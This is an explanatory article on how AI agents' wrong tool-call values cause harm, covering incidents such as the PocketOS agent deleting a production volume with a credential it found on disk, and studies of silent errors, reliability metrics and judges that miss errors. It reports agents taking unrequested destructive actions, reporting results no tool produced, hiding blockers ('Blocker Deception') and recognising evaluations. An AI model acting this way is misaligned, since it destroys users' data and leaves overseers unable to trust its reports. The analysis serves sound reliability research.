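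Another customer made the same call eleven days earlier and fared worse. *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a post on Railway's forum, describes how the customer had two volumes attached in the same place and deleted the one with the production data. Nothing in the post suggests that an agent was involved. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and the thread closed without a recovery. If the customer had deleted the volume through Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to undo it. Within days of the PocketOS deletion, Railway added the same delay to API deletions, a change that its *Changelog #0288* (2026) attributes to that incident.

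### What the agent's "confession" is worth

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The agent wrote that it had guessed the deletion would be "scoped to staging only", had not checked whether environments shared the volume, and had broken the rules it was given. Crane presents this as an admission "on the record", and many headlines did the same.

The model's answer is weak evidence of what caused the call. The Daily WTF, a site that collects software failures, points out that the rules were in the model's context, so the model could list the ones it had broken without any insight into why it had broken them. Crane's question also invited an apology, and Live Science's *I violated every principle I was given* notes that AI agents can be sycophantic. Text that the model wrote before the call would be better evidence, because it could have influenced the call, but Crane's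 post includes none.

Other evidence supports parts of the agent's statement. The agent was working in staging, and Crane confirms that nobody had asked for a deletion. But almost the only evidence that it believed the deletion would stay within staging is what it wrote afterwards. It might just as well have had no belief about which environment the volume served.

### How far excessive permission was to blame

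The damage at PocketOS required both a wrong identifier and a token with excessive permissions. If the identifier had belonged to a volume that only staging used, the deletion would still have been unrequested, but it would probably have destroyed only test data. If the token had allowed only domain changes, Railway would have refused the call whatever the identifier was.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have had a narrower token. Crane says Railway's tokens have no scopes and every one is "effectively root", meaning it can do anything. Abdelwahab lists four levels of access and says this token had the broadest, though he concedes that the steps for creating a token didn't make the choice obvious. The Daily WTF created a token and found that narrower ones exist, but even the narrowest can do anything within its environment. So PocketOS could have limited the token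 to one project, but not to changing domains, and any token that could change production's domains could also have deleted production's volumes.

PocketOS also left the token in a file where the agent could find it. Excessive permission seems the larger failure. The agent didn't need production credentials for its task, and a limit on permissions works even when the model is wrong.

The same diagnosis applies less well to DataTalks.Club. Grigorev had asked the agent to delete resources in that AWS account, so it needed some permission to delete. A more specific rule could have excluded the course database, but someone would have had to write it in advance.

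Permissions explain even less in the Lobstar Wilde case, because the agent was supposed to send tokens to strangers. The permission it needed to send $300 also let it send $450,000, so only a limit on the amount would have blocked the larger transfer. In general, the closer a harmful call is to the agent's ordinary work, the less it helps to restrict which tools the agent may use, and preventing a call like this one requires checking the values passed to the tool.

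### Why authorised calls meet no resistance

Programs rely on services to carry out authorised requests. A script that deploys software overnight, for example, would stall if the service waited for confirmation. According to Abdelwahab, Railway's API runs an operation when an authenticated client calls it. Railway handled the agent's request as it would have handled one from such a script.

The Daily WTF defends the convention, arguing that the right credentials are hard enough to get that a service can assume the caller intends the request. That was reasonable when a person had to obtain the token, look up the operation and write the request. PocketOS's agent found a token on disk and used it as a step in an unrelated task. Having the token proved that the agent had access to the account, but not that the account's owner wanted the volume deleted.

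None of the receiving systems had the information that would have shown the call was wrong. The blockchain had no record of how large a gift the agent intended, and AWS had no access to Grigorev's instruction to delete only the duplicates. Checking every value against the service's own data would not have caught the errors either, because the balance, the resources and the volume all existed.

Crane wants services to require a confirmation that an agent cannot complete by itself, such as one sent by text message or email. Several commenters on Hacker News objected that an agent would answer yes to "are you sure?", or make a second call if the service required two. They are probably right about a bare prompt. A confirmation is more useful if it gives a person new information, and the DataTalks.Club incident is a small piece of evidence for this. When Grigorev saw a list of the resources Terraform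 was about to create, he realised something was wrong and stopped the run. About an hour later, he saw the agent's reason for using `terraform destroy` but no list of resources, and let it continue.

| Incident | Wrong value | Why it passed | Was the loss reversible? | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lobstar Wilde | Amount: the whole balance of 52 million tokens instead of the roughly $300 worth just bought | The wallet owned the tokens, and nothing capped the amount | No. The recipient sold the tokens, and later fee income came from publicity | Compare the amount with the change in balance since before the purchase, or cap each gift |
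| DataTalks.Club | State file (implicit): an older copy that listed production | The credentials allowed deletion, and automatic approval skipped the confirmation | Yes, after 24 hours, from a snapshot that only AWS could reach | Show a person the list of resources before deleting them |
| PocketOS | Volume identifier: a volume that held production data, apparently taken for staging's alone | The token covered the whole account, and the API deleted at once | Yes, after about two days, although Railway's documentation called such deletions permanent | Look up which environments use the volume, or refuse production credentials to a staging task |

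## How one wrong value affects the rest of a task

In those three incidents, the wrong call did damage immediately, but a wrong value in a call that only reads data does damage later, through the calls and messages that rely on the result.

Suppose the customer with the broken lamp also bought a smaller lamp that week, for $30, on order A-7713. The agent swaps two digits when it looks up the order:

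`get_order(order="A-7713")`

The service returns a lamp, a price and a delivery date, just as it would for the right order. The agent takes the price from this observation and writes:

`issue_refund(customer="C-2048", order="A-7713", amount=3000, currency="USD", destination_account="ACC-9120")`

The agent then tells the customer that it has refunded the full price of the lamp. The only mistake was in the lookup. The agent copied the amount correctly, and its message matches the refund. Even a payment system that checks the order's owner and price would find nothing wrong, because the customer and the amount both match the wrong order.

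### One wrong argument in 1,085 pairs of runs

The most direct measurement of this effect comes from *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do*, a study by the independent researcher Bhaskar Gurram. Seven models each did every task twice, using simulated weather, calendar and medical tools. In one run, software intercepted the model's first tool call, replaced one argument with a wrong but schema-valid value, such as swapping Manchester for London, and executed the altered call. Because the swap happened after the agent had written the call, the agent could not reject the wrong value and could only notice that the tool's output didn't fit the request.

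The share of runs that ended wrong rose from 52.4% without the swap to 74.5% with it, an increase of 22.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 18.4 to 25.5). Of the 516 tasks that the agents got right without the swap, 286 went wrong with it. In another 47 pairs of runs, only the run with the swap ended right. Most of these were probably due to chance, since two identical runs of GPT-4o-mini disagreed on about 15% of results.

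The overall figure includes many runs in which the wrong value never reached a tool. In 351 pairs, the agent executed no call in either run, so both runs counted as wrong regardless of what the software did. Gurram therefore also looked at the 376 pairs in which the altered run executed at least one call and no call failed validation. In those pairs, the error rate rose 44.7 points, from 26.3% to 71.0%. This increase describes the selected pairs but is not a clean causal estimate, because they were chosen by what happened after the swap. It is probably closer to what happens with a working agent, since most of its calls run.

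Two models often executed no tools, which limited how much a wrong argument could affect them. Gemini 2.0 Flash executed none in 165 of its 175 altered runs, and GPT-4o-mini executed none in 95 of 175. Their error rates rose by only 0.6 and 2.9 points respectively, compared with 24.6 to 36.0 for the other five models. Ranking the models by this increase alone would put Gemini 2.0 Flash first, even though it was the least useful agent.

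The 286 runs that turned from right to wrong ended as follows:

| How the run ended | Runs |
|---|---|
| The agent never repeated the call with the right argument | 157 |
| The agent left out a call that the task required | 48 |
| The agent refused or gave up | 39 |
| The agent reported a result or change that no call had produced | 27 |
| The calls were right but the answer contained wrong values | 9 |
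| Every call failed the schema check | 6 |

In 152 of the 157 runs, the agent had originally written the correct argument, so the surviving error was the injected one. In 135 of them, the final answer also contained values that the right observation doesn't support. The 39 refusals may be the least harmful failures here, because an agent that says it cannot find an appointment leaves the user no worse informed, while one that reads out another patient's record misleads them.

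These numbers don't measure the error rate of current products. The models are old, and the best of them, o3-mini, contributed only 35 pairs. The tools were simulated. The harness listed the tools without their schemas, so the models often guessed argument names incorrectly. When Gurram showed GPT-4o-mini the schemas, its accuracy on undisturbed tasks rose from 28.2% to 54.5%. The experiment also covered only one argument in the first call.

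Real mistakes might be harder to recover from in one respect. In the experiment, the conversation presumably still showed that the agent had asked about London, next to an observation about Manchester. When a model picks Manchester by itself, its call and the observation match, so that sign of the error is missing.

### Why a panel of model judges saw almost nothing

Gurram scored the runs with a program, called a structured validator, that contains no language model. It works out from the user's request which calls the task needs, then recomputes the correct observation, which is possible because the simulated tools nearly always return the same output for the same arguments. A run counts as correct only if it passes all four checks. If a user asks for the weather in London and the tool receives Manchester, the run fails two of them:

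| Check | Requirement | The Manchester run |
|---|---|---|
| Tools | The agent executed every required call | Passes |
| Parameters | The values that actually ran match the request | Fails |
| State | The changes made are the ones the task needs | Does not apply, because the task only reads |
| Answer | The reported values agree with the correct observation | Fails, because the temperature is Manchester's |

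Gurram then scored the same 1,085 pairs with methods that look only at the final answer. One was a majority vote of three model judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o-mini). Another was a rule that accepts an answer if it contains certain words from a reference text.

| Scoring method | Wrong without the swap | Wrong with the swap | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured validator | 52.4% | 74.5% | +22.0 |
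| Three model judges | 67.2% | 69.7% | +2.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini judge alone | 51.4% | 56.0% | +4.6 |
| Word-matching rule | 35.0% | 31.8% | −3.2 |

The judges' +2.5 points could be due to chance, since the confidence interval runs from −0.2 to 5.6. Their reference texts described the task ("Weather analysis for Mumbai") without giving the answer, so a judge that read a plausible temperature could not tell which city it belonged to. The judges also marked about two thirds of answers wrong without the swap, so few answers could change from right to wrong. The word-matching rule accepted answers about the wrong city because they still contained other words from the reference.

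The validator also has weaknesses. Gurram wrote some of its rules while looking at the same data, and its verdict differed from the majority verdict of three human annotators on 18 of 85 runs. The recomputed observations supported the validator in 16 of those runs and the annotators in none, but only one person made that comparison. The annotators had read the same uninformative references as the judges.

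A model judge that saw the executed call and the correct observation would probably do much better, so the comparison is mainly evidence against judging answers without that information. Gurram also made this mistake in earlier versions of the paper, which relied on the model judges and put the effect at 3.4 points on a larger set of runs.

### Wrong values compared with wrong tools

Choosing the wrong tool may be the more frequent mistake for some models, but a wrong value seems to be harder to recover from. Xiong, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *More Vulnerable than You Think*, took runs on ToolBench, a collection of tasks for real web services, cut them off partway and added one faulty call. They then let the agent continue and measured how often it still completed the task. These are the losses for four of the nine models, in percentage points:

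| Model | Wrong tool | Empty argument | Wrong argument name | Wrong value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 2.2 | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 2.2 | 13.0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.4 | 11.7 | 15.4 | 13.0 |
| InternLM2.5 20B | 4.6 | 10.8 | 12.0 | 20.3 |

A wrong value hurt performance more than a wrong tool in all nine models except Llama 3.1 8B. Xiong and colleagues explain that agents detect a wrong tool and switch to another, but tend to accept the response to a wrong value and continue. A larger model did little to reduce the loss from wrong values. The 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model lost 5.3 points with an empty argument and 13.6 with a wrong value. The Qwen2.5 model ten times its size lost almost nothing with an empty argument, but nearly as much as the smaller model with a wrong value. This may be partly because an empty argument often produces an error message, while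 a wrong value usually doesn't.

The size of the gap is less certain than its direction. Xiong and colleagues write that most argument faults lower performance by over 12 points, but only 8 of their 27 results show a drop that large. They also tested the faults on different sets of tasks. Before any fault was introduced, GPT-4o completed 84.2% of the tasks used to test wrong tools and 74.2% of those used to test wrong values, so the second set was evidently harder.

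GPT-4o's loss of 2.4 points also looks small next to Gurram's results. It may be an underestimate, because ToolBench uses a language model as judge, which could miss a wrong value for the same reasons Gurram's panel did.

### Silent errors

A silent error gives neither the agent nor the surrounding software any signal that something went wrong. Gurram also tried a monitor that stops runs after repeated tool errors. It stopped 3.2% of runs with a wrong argument and 3.5% of runs of the same tasks without one.

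Newer models have trouble with this too. In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested twelve models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 1,106 tasks that remained solvable even though the tools were deliberately unreliable. Some tools timed out, returned results in an unexpected format, or contradicted each other. In tasks with what the study calls an invocation error, the agent picked the right tool, but the software connecting the agent to the tool dropped, renamed, shortened or replaced an argument, or rejected the call.

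Tasks with an altered argument had the lowest success rate for all twelve models. GPT-5.4 solved 28.3% of them, compared with 72.7% of the tasks with an unexpected output format. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 27.2% and 65.5%, respectively. An unexpected format is visible in the observation, and the model can usually still read the value, whereas an observation based on an altered argument may look normal.

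The comparison isn't exact. Some invocation errors did return an error message, and Tian and colleagues assigned each fault only to tasks that suited it, so the tasks may have differed in difficulty. The comparison is still the best evidence here that Gurram's result isn't limited to old models.

Tian and colleagues also tested whether agents fail because they cannot recover or because they don't know what went wrong. Using 200 tasks and five models, they gave the agents a second chance after a failure. Ten extra rounds of interaction raised success by 3.5 to 11.5 points, while a short hint about the fault raised it by 25.5 to 35.5. GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84.0% with the hint and 52.0% with only the extra rounds. So these agents could often fix a problem once they knew what it was. But the hints came from people who had planted the fault. In ordinary use, a silent error goes unnoticed, so nobody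 can supply a hint.

### Visible errors

An error message is better than a silent failure, but the agent may still repeat the same call. Tian and colleagues found that, right after the first failed call, agents tried the same tool again in 44% to 76% of cases. Retrying makes sense after a timeout, but it doesn't help if the argument is still wrong. Both the strongest and the weaker models had high retry rates, so retrying by itself made little difference.

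Very small models may even become more likely to repeat a call after seeing it fail. Gumaan (2026), in *Feedback That Backfires*, tested six models with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, far smaller than the models behind most commercial agents. The failed calls had typical faults, such as a missing argument or a date in the wrong format. For each one, Gumaan compared the probability *P* that the model would write exactly that call before and after the failure entered the conversation:

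gain = log *P*(call | conversation before the failure) − log *P*(call | conversation with the call and its error message)

The gain was negative for all six models, which means that the error message made the failed call more likely instead of less. Among four candidate calls, the average probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 to 0.54. When the models always chose the most likely next token, they reproduced the failed call exactly in 19% of cases on average, compared with none before the failure. The smallest model did so in 43% of cases, and two of the others never did.

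Small models become more likely to repeat a failed call mainly because its text is in the conversation and they tend to copy it, rather than because they don't understand error messages. When Gumaan replaced the error message with an acknowledgement that didn't reveal whether the call had succeeded, 83% of the effect remained. The correct call shares most of its text with the failed one, so it also became more likely, but by much less.

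The remedies that worked removed that text or blocked it. When the harness replaced the failed call with a short description of what had gone wrong, 76% of the effect disappeared. An instruction not to repeat failed calls didn't help. Deleting the failed attempt altogether was worst. It multiplied exact repeats by 2.6 because it returned the model to the situation that had produced the mistake.

It is unclear whether this matters for large models. Within each model family, the effect was weaker in the larger version, and a line fitted to the six results reaches zero at about 38 billion parameters. Leaving out one model at a time puts that point anywhere from 20 to 79 billion, and Gumaan warns against relying on the estimate.

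### How earlier errors make new ones more likely

A wrong value can also lead to errors in later steps that don't use it. A model that sees its own past errors in the conversation makes more new ones, an effect that Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) call self-conditioning in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*.

Sinha and colleagues used a test simple enough to separate new errors from those carried over from earlier turns. They gave the model a list of words, each with a number, and had it keep a running total as the user named one word per turn. They counted a turn as correct if the model added the new number correctly to its own previous total, even if that total was wrong. They then rewrote the conversation so that a chosen share of the earlier totals was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100.

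The more errors the history contained, the less accurate the models were. Length alone also hurt the smaller models, which did worse at turn 100 than at turn 1 even with a perfect history. Length barely affected large models such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, but they still got worse as the share of past errors grew. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will follow a history full of mistakes with more mistakes. Gumaan's small models copied their failed calls, apparently for a similar reason.

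Reasoning before each answer removed the effect. With this "thinking" switched on, Qwen3 models were just as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong. Their reasoning rarely if ever referred back to earlier answers, which may be why. Most leading models now reason this way, so self-conditioning may be a smaller problem than it was in 2025. However, Sinha and colleagues tested this on only one family of models.

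Reasoning does not, however, correct a wrong value the model inherits from an earlier step. Suppose an agent keeps a running total of the day's refunds and in the morning enters a $50 refund as $500. Even if it adds every later refund correctly, the total it reports will be $450 too high. In Sinha's scoring, only the morning's turn would count as an error.

Sinha and colleagues also tried telling models to recheck their total at every turn, with mixed results. Some ran out of context sooner, and others made new arithmetic mistakes while checking. Keeping only the most recent turns in the conversation worked better. This can be consistent with Gumaan's finding that deleting a failed call makes things worse, because every turn in the running-total task brings a new word, so the model never faces the same situation twice.

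Some evidence suggests that self-conditioning occurs in more realistic work. Sinha and colleagues reviewed a published set of failed agent runs and judged that the failures resembled self-conditioning in about 20% of cases on GAIA (a test of general assistants), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household tasks). These estimates are loose because they include agents that misjudged their progress or made needlessly long plans, and because there was no comparison with an error-free history.

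Errors don't always grow as they pass from step to step. *Hallucination Cascade* (Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues, 2026) tested chains of models on factual questions, with each model after the first revising the earlier answers. In chains of three, a score for unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first model to 0.272 after the last, while factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. Those models could check a doubtful claim against the original question and what they had learned in training. Training doesn't cover what a customer paid for a lamp, so a second agent that reads "$30" in the conversation has to look up the order again to find the mistake.

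### What the final report leaves out

The user is often the last person who could catch a wrong value, and usually sees only the agent's final report. In the lamp case, a customer who reads "I have refunded $30 for order A-7713" can object, but one who reads "I have refunded your lamp" won't notice the error until the money arrives.

Agents sometimes report a tool's result without having executed any tool. In Gurram's tests, the share of runs in which this happened ranged from none for GPT-4o to at least 38.5% for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 42.5% for Hermes 3, a small open model. The harness caused much of this. In 462 of the 469 runs in which a commercial model executed no tool, the model had written a call and a final answer together, and the harness accepted the answer and ended the run before executing the call. The answer therefore contained a result the model had predicted. A harness that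 stops the model after each call would prevent most of these cases.

A related problem is that current models sometimes fail to mention something that blocked their work, such as a missing file. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (OpenAI, November 2026) reported that the new models did this more often than GPT-6 Astra in two tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". On most other alignment tests the new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra, and they took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks.

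An agent can hide an error by leaving it out of its report. Suppose an agent processing a refund gets an error because the shop's price list is missing. If it estimates the price and reports only that the refund is complete, the shop doesn't know about the error and has no reason to check the amount.

OpenAI says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, which suggests that the models can report obstacles when told to. But the tests may understate the problem in ordinary use, because a model that recognises a test may report obstacles more carefully during it. The system card, as quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026), also reports that Astra showed more signs of recognising when it was being evaluated.

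## How small error rates multiply across arguments, calls and repeated runs

Even if an agent never repeated a mistake or passed one on, it would still have many chances to make one. Suppose settling the lamp complaint takes eight calls, such as looking up the customer, reading the order and issuing the refund, and each call has five arguments. The task then depends on 40 values, and if it is all-or-nothing, every value must be right.

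If an agent gets each argument right with probability *p*, and its mistakes are independent of each other, a call with *m* arguments is right with probability *p*ᵐ. A task of *n* such calls is right with probability *p*ᵐⁿ. With 99% accuracy per argument, a task with 40 arguments in total is right with probability 0.99⁴⁰, or about 67%, so the agent would fail about a third of such tasks.

| Error rate per argument | Success with 5 arguments | With 40 | With 200 |
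|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 95.1% | 66.9% | 13.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 99.5% | 96.1% | 81.9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99.95% | 99.6% | 98.0% |

To succeed at 99% of 40-argument tasks, the agent needs *p* = 0.99^(1/40), or about 0.99975, which is one error in roughly 4,000 arguments. When failures are rare, the task failure rate is close to the number of arguments times the error rate per argument, so halving the number of arguments helps about as much as halving the error rate. If the shop's own code filled in three of the five arguments in every call, the model would supply 16 values instead of 40, and success would rise from 67% to 85% with the same model.

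### Errors that get repaired

The formula underestimates success if some mistakes are fixed before they do harm. If *r* is the probability that an error is caught and repaired, an argument ends up right with probability *p* + (1 − *p*)*r*. With *r* = 0.5, accuracy per argument rises from 99% to 99.5%, and success over 40 arguments rises from 67% to about 82%.

One half may be a reasonable guess for *r*, since agents in Gurram's experiment still succeeded after one wrong value on about 45% of the tasks they had previously got right. But *r* is probably much lower for silent errors than for visible ones. To get from 67% to 99% by repairs alone, the shop would have to catch 39 of every 40 errors, including most of the silent ones.

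Checking can also do harm by replacing a right value with a wrong one. At 99% accuracy, right values outnumber wrong ones 99 to 1, so a check that fixes half of the wrong values but spoils one right value in 200 gains almost nothing. This could well happen when the model checks its own work, as in Sinha's running-total test.

### Errors that come together

The assumption that errors are independent is also doubtful. Suppose the agent reads five values from the order once and copies them correctly into all eight calls. It has five chances to go wrong instead of 40, and it succeeds 95% of the time. Accuracy per argument still averages 99%, but each misread value makes eight arguments wrong, so the same number of wrong arguments spoils fewer tasks.

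A 1% error rate over 40 arguments can produce any success rate from 60% to 99%, depending on how the errors are distributed across tasks. Success is 60% if no task has more than one error, and 99% if every failed task has all 40 arguments wrong. The 67% from the formula is near the bottom of that range.

Self-conditioning, where past errors make new ones more likely, also bunches errors together. If a single unrepaired error fails the whole task, any errors after the first don't change the outcome. They do lower the measured accuracy per argument, so a formula that uses that accuracy will underestimate how many tasks the agent completes.

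Tasks also differ in difficulty. If the agent gets every argument right in half of its tasks and 98% of them right in the other half, its average accuracy is again 99%. It now succeeds 72% of the time, the average of 100% on the easy tasks and 45% on the hard ones. That overall rate is higher than 67%, but most customers with a hard request get a wrong result.

### Repeating the same task: pass^k and pass@k

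Running each task several times shows whether an agent fails occasionally on everything or constantly on a few kinds of request, which a single success rate doesn't show. *τ-bench* (Yao et al., 2024), which tests agents serving simulated retail and airline customers, introduced a measure for this called pass^k, the probability that *k* separate attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged over tasks.

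You can estimate pass^*k* for a task by running it *n* times (*n* now counts attempts, not calls) and counting the successes, *c*. The estimate is C(*c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*), where C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* attempts out of *n*. If four of five attempts succeeded, six of the ten possible pairs contain two successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 60%. Squaring the 80% success rate would give 64%, but that method overestimates pass^2 on average when there are only a few attempts.

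The older, similarly named pass@k is the probability that *at least one* of *k* attempts succeeds, estimated as 1 − C(*n* − *c*, *k*)/C(*n*, *k*). In the same example, pass@2 is 100% because every pair contains a success. This is a sensible measure for writing code, where a programmer can test several attempts and keep one that works, but not for issuing refunds, where a shop can't make several attempts and choose among them.

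Two agents that both succeed half the time on a single try can differ enormously on these measures:

| Agent | Single try | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always succeeds on half the tasks, never on the rest | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Succeeds half the time on every task | 50% | 0.4% | 99.6% |

The 0.4% is 0.5⁸, the average success rate raised to the eighth power. For any mix of tasks, pass^k is at least the average success rate raised to the power k and at most the average success rate itself. The first agent is usually much easier to work with, because the shop can identify the requests it always fails and send those to a person.

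Real agents fall in between. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) recounts that GPT-4o, a 2024 model, succeeded on 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks in a single try, but on only 25% in all eight of eight tries. (The paper labels the second figure "pass@8", but pass@8 requires only one success in eight, so it can't be lower than the single-try rate.) If all the tasks had been equally hard, multiplying the single-try rate across eight tries would have given about 2%.

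Even pass^k is an average over tasks. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) points out that it doesn't show how consistency changes on individual tasks, and adds paired statistical tests to detect those changes. An update that makes an agent more consistent on refunds but less consistent on exchanges could leave pass^k unchanged.

### What five runs per task showed

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), first released as a preprint in February 2026, is the best-known attempt to measure reliability separately from accuracy. It defines twelve measures in four groups: consistency (whether repeated runs turn out alike), robustness (whether an agent copes with faults and rephrased instructions), predictability (whether its stated confidence matches its results) and safety (how often it breaks rules and how badly).

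The current version covers 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted every task five times and was set, where possible, to choose the most likely next token. There were 165 tasks from GAIA and 26 from the airline part of τ-bench. The other 24 airline tasks were left out because they had errors such as wrong answer keys.

Each task is run five times, and if a share *p̂* of the runs succeed, its outcome consistency is (2*p̂* − 1)². Five successes or five failures score 1, a four-to-one split scores 0.36, and a three-to-two split scores 0.04. In February, *New Paper*, by Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan, reported scores of 30% to 75% for 14 models, but it used a faulty formula that gave zero to every task without five matching outcomes. Those scores are therefore better read as the share of tasks on which all five runs had the same outcome. With the corrected formula,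 Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists scores between 0.55 and 0.87.

An agent that fails the same way every time counts as consistent, so these scores don't measure how often an agent is right. The least accurate agent on the tracker, at 16.7%, has an outcome consistency of 0.80, while one with an accuracy of 71.1% has 0.71.

Rabanser and colleagues' main conclusion is that 24 months of rapid progress in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. On the airline tasks, accuracy rose by 19 points from GPT-5.2 to GPT-5.5, but outcome consistency rose by only 0.034. Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives an accuracy of 60.3% and a consistency of 0.795, and Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* gives 79.5% and 0.829.

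However, pass^2 can be calculated from the same numbers if both describe the same five runs, and it leads to a different conclusion. With five runs per task, the chance that two of them disagree is 0.625 × (1 − consistency), which is 12.8% for GPT-5.2 and 10.7% for GPT-5.5. In half of the disagreeing pairs, only the first run succeeded, so subtracting half of the disagreement rate from the accuracy gives a pass^2 of about 54% for GPT-5.2 and 74% for GPT-5.5.

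So pass^2 rose by as much as accuracy did. Rabanser and colleagues designed their measures so that higher accuracy wouldn't automatically raise them, which is reasonable for studying steadiness by itself. But a shop that needs every refund to be right cares about pass^k, and GPT-5.5 was considerably more reliable by that measure.

It was still far too unreliable for unattended payments. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that for autonomous work with high stakes, unpredictable failures stop mattering only between 99.9% and 99.999% accuracy. Across 40 independent arguments, that would allow one unrepaired error per 40,000 arguments at the lower end and one per 4 million at the upper.

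Incorrect charges and refunds were the most common rule violations on τ-bench across all models, though the newest models had far fewer violations overall. GPT-4o classified these violations, so the counts depend on the judgement of an old model. The study also used one harness per benchmark, and its 26 airline tasks are too few to measure small differences between models reliably.

### Easy questions, asked repeatedly

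A newer test suggests that the gap between one try and many persists even on simple tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people can answer, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four, each with an original and three close variants.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. They all reached 100% on the family version of pass@4, so they evidently could solve every family. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the 92.4% to GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models now available. Among all 18 models, the gap between succeeding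 at least once and succeeding every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 points.

If a family counts as consistent only when the model answers all four variants correctly in all four runs, it requires 16 correct answers. If each answer had a 97% chance of being correct and errors were independent, only 61% of families would be consistent. The measured 85.8% would then mean that errors cluster in certain families, much as GPT-4o's failures clustered in certain retail tasks.

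The same models would probably do better on ordinary easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues kept an original question only if at least one of five test models got it wrong in four tries. The exam also has no tools, and 73% of the wrong answers were on visual perception. An agent avoids most of that difficulty if it copies an order number from text rather than reading it from a screenshot.

### Whether the risk is constant during a long task

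For an open-ended task, such as fixing a program, nobody knows in advance how many arguments the agent will have to get right. The time a person would need for the task can serve as a rough substitute. In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of that human time. This is the multiplication formula with minutes in place of arguments. Ord's reasoning is also similar, since longer tasks have more steps and a failure at any step can end the attempt.

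Under this constant-hazard model, an agent's success rate on a task that takes a person *t* minutes is 2^(−*t*/*h*), where *h* is the agent's half-life in minutes, the task length at which it succeeds half the time. The agent would succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as *h*, and 99% of the time only on tasks about a seventieth as long. An agent with a half-life of ten hours would be 99% reliable on tasks of up to about nine minutes.

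The data come from METR, an organisation that tests how long a task AI agents can complete. If the hazard were constant, the task length for 80% success would be about a third of the length for 50% success. This prediction already fitted imperfectly in 2025, when *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) reported a quarter to a sixth. Agents failed more often on short tasks than a constant hazard would imply.

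In February 2026 Ord withdrew the hypothesis that the hazard is constant, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. When a more flexible curve, the Weibull, is fitted to METR's data, its shape parameter is around 0.6 for most models, where 1 would mean a constant hazard and anything lower a declining one. Ord concluded that an agent becomes less likely to fail as a task goes on. He also warned that METR's own curve fits slightly better than the Weibull and puts the task length for 99% success 20 times higher. Because the two estimates differ so much, neither curve is much use to anyone who needs 99% reliability.

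However, those curves don't establish that the risk declines. Suppose some tasks are easy for the agent and others are hard, but each has its own constant hazard. As tasks get longer, the agent soon fails nearly all the hard ones, so the remaining successes are mostly on easy ones. The combined curve flattens as if the hazard were declining, even though it is constant within each task. Zhao (2026) proves in *Within-task hazards of AI agents* that such a mixture can reproduce METR's curve exactly unless the curve is too steep, and that a mixture of tasks with rising hazards can too.

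Repeated runs can show whether the hazard is constant, falling or rising during a task. With a constant hazard, two successful runs of a one-hour task are as likely as one successful run of a two-hour task of the same difficulty, since both require two hours without a failure. The task length at which pass^2 is 50% should therefore be half the length at which a single run has a 50% chance of success. That length should be less than half if the hazard falls during a task, because two fresh starts are riskier than one long run, and more than half if the hazard rises.

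METR's repeated runs provide some evidence of a rising hazard. If the hazard were constant, the 50% length for four successes in a row would be four times shorter than for a single run. Zhao cites an analysis by Alfredo Merlet Echavarría that found it only 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter on average. In Zhao's own analysis, no model showed clear evidence of a falling hazard. In METR's older data release, the five strongest models all showed a rising hazard when Zhao compared runs from different batches.

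The result is less solid in the newer release, where nine of the ten strongest models showed a rising hazard in the main analysis, but none did when Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on. The method also assumes that long tasks are no harder, minute for minute, than short ones. If they are harder for an AI, the same pattern would appear even if the risk stayed constant throughout each task. Zhao suggests settling this by having agents attempt the same task at several lengths. A shop could run this test by giving its agent the first 10, 20 and 40 refunds from one day's list, several times each.

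## Why average scores with partial credit mislead

Suppose a shop tests two agents on the same 100 refunds. Each refund takes five arguments, and each agent gets 450 of the 500 values right, an average of 90%. The difference is in where their mistakes fall:

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Refunds with all five values right | 50 | 90 |
| Refunds with one value wrong | 50 | 0 |
| Refunds with all five values wrong | 0 | 10 |
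| Average share of values right | 90% | 90% |
| Full-pass rate | 50% | 90% |

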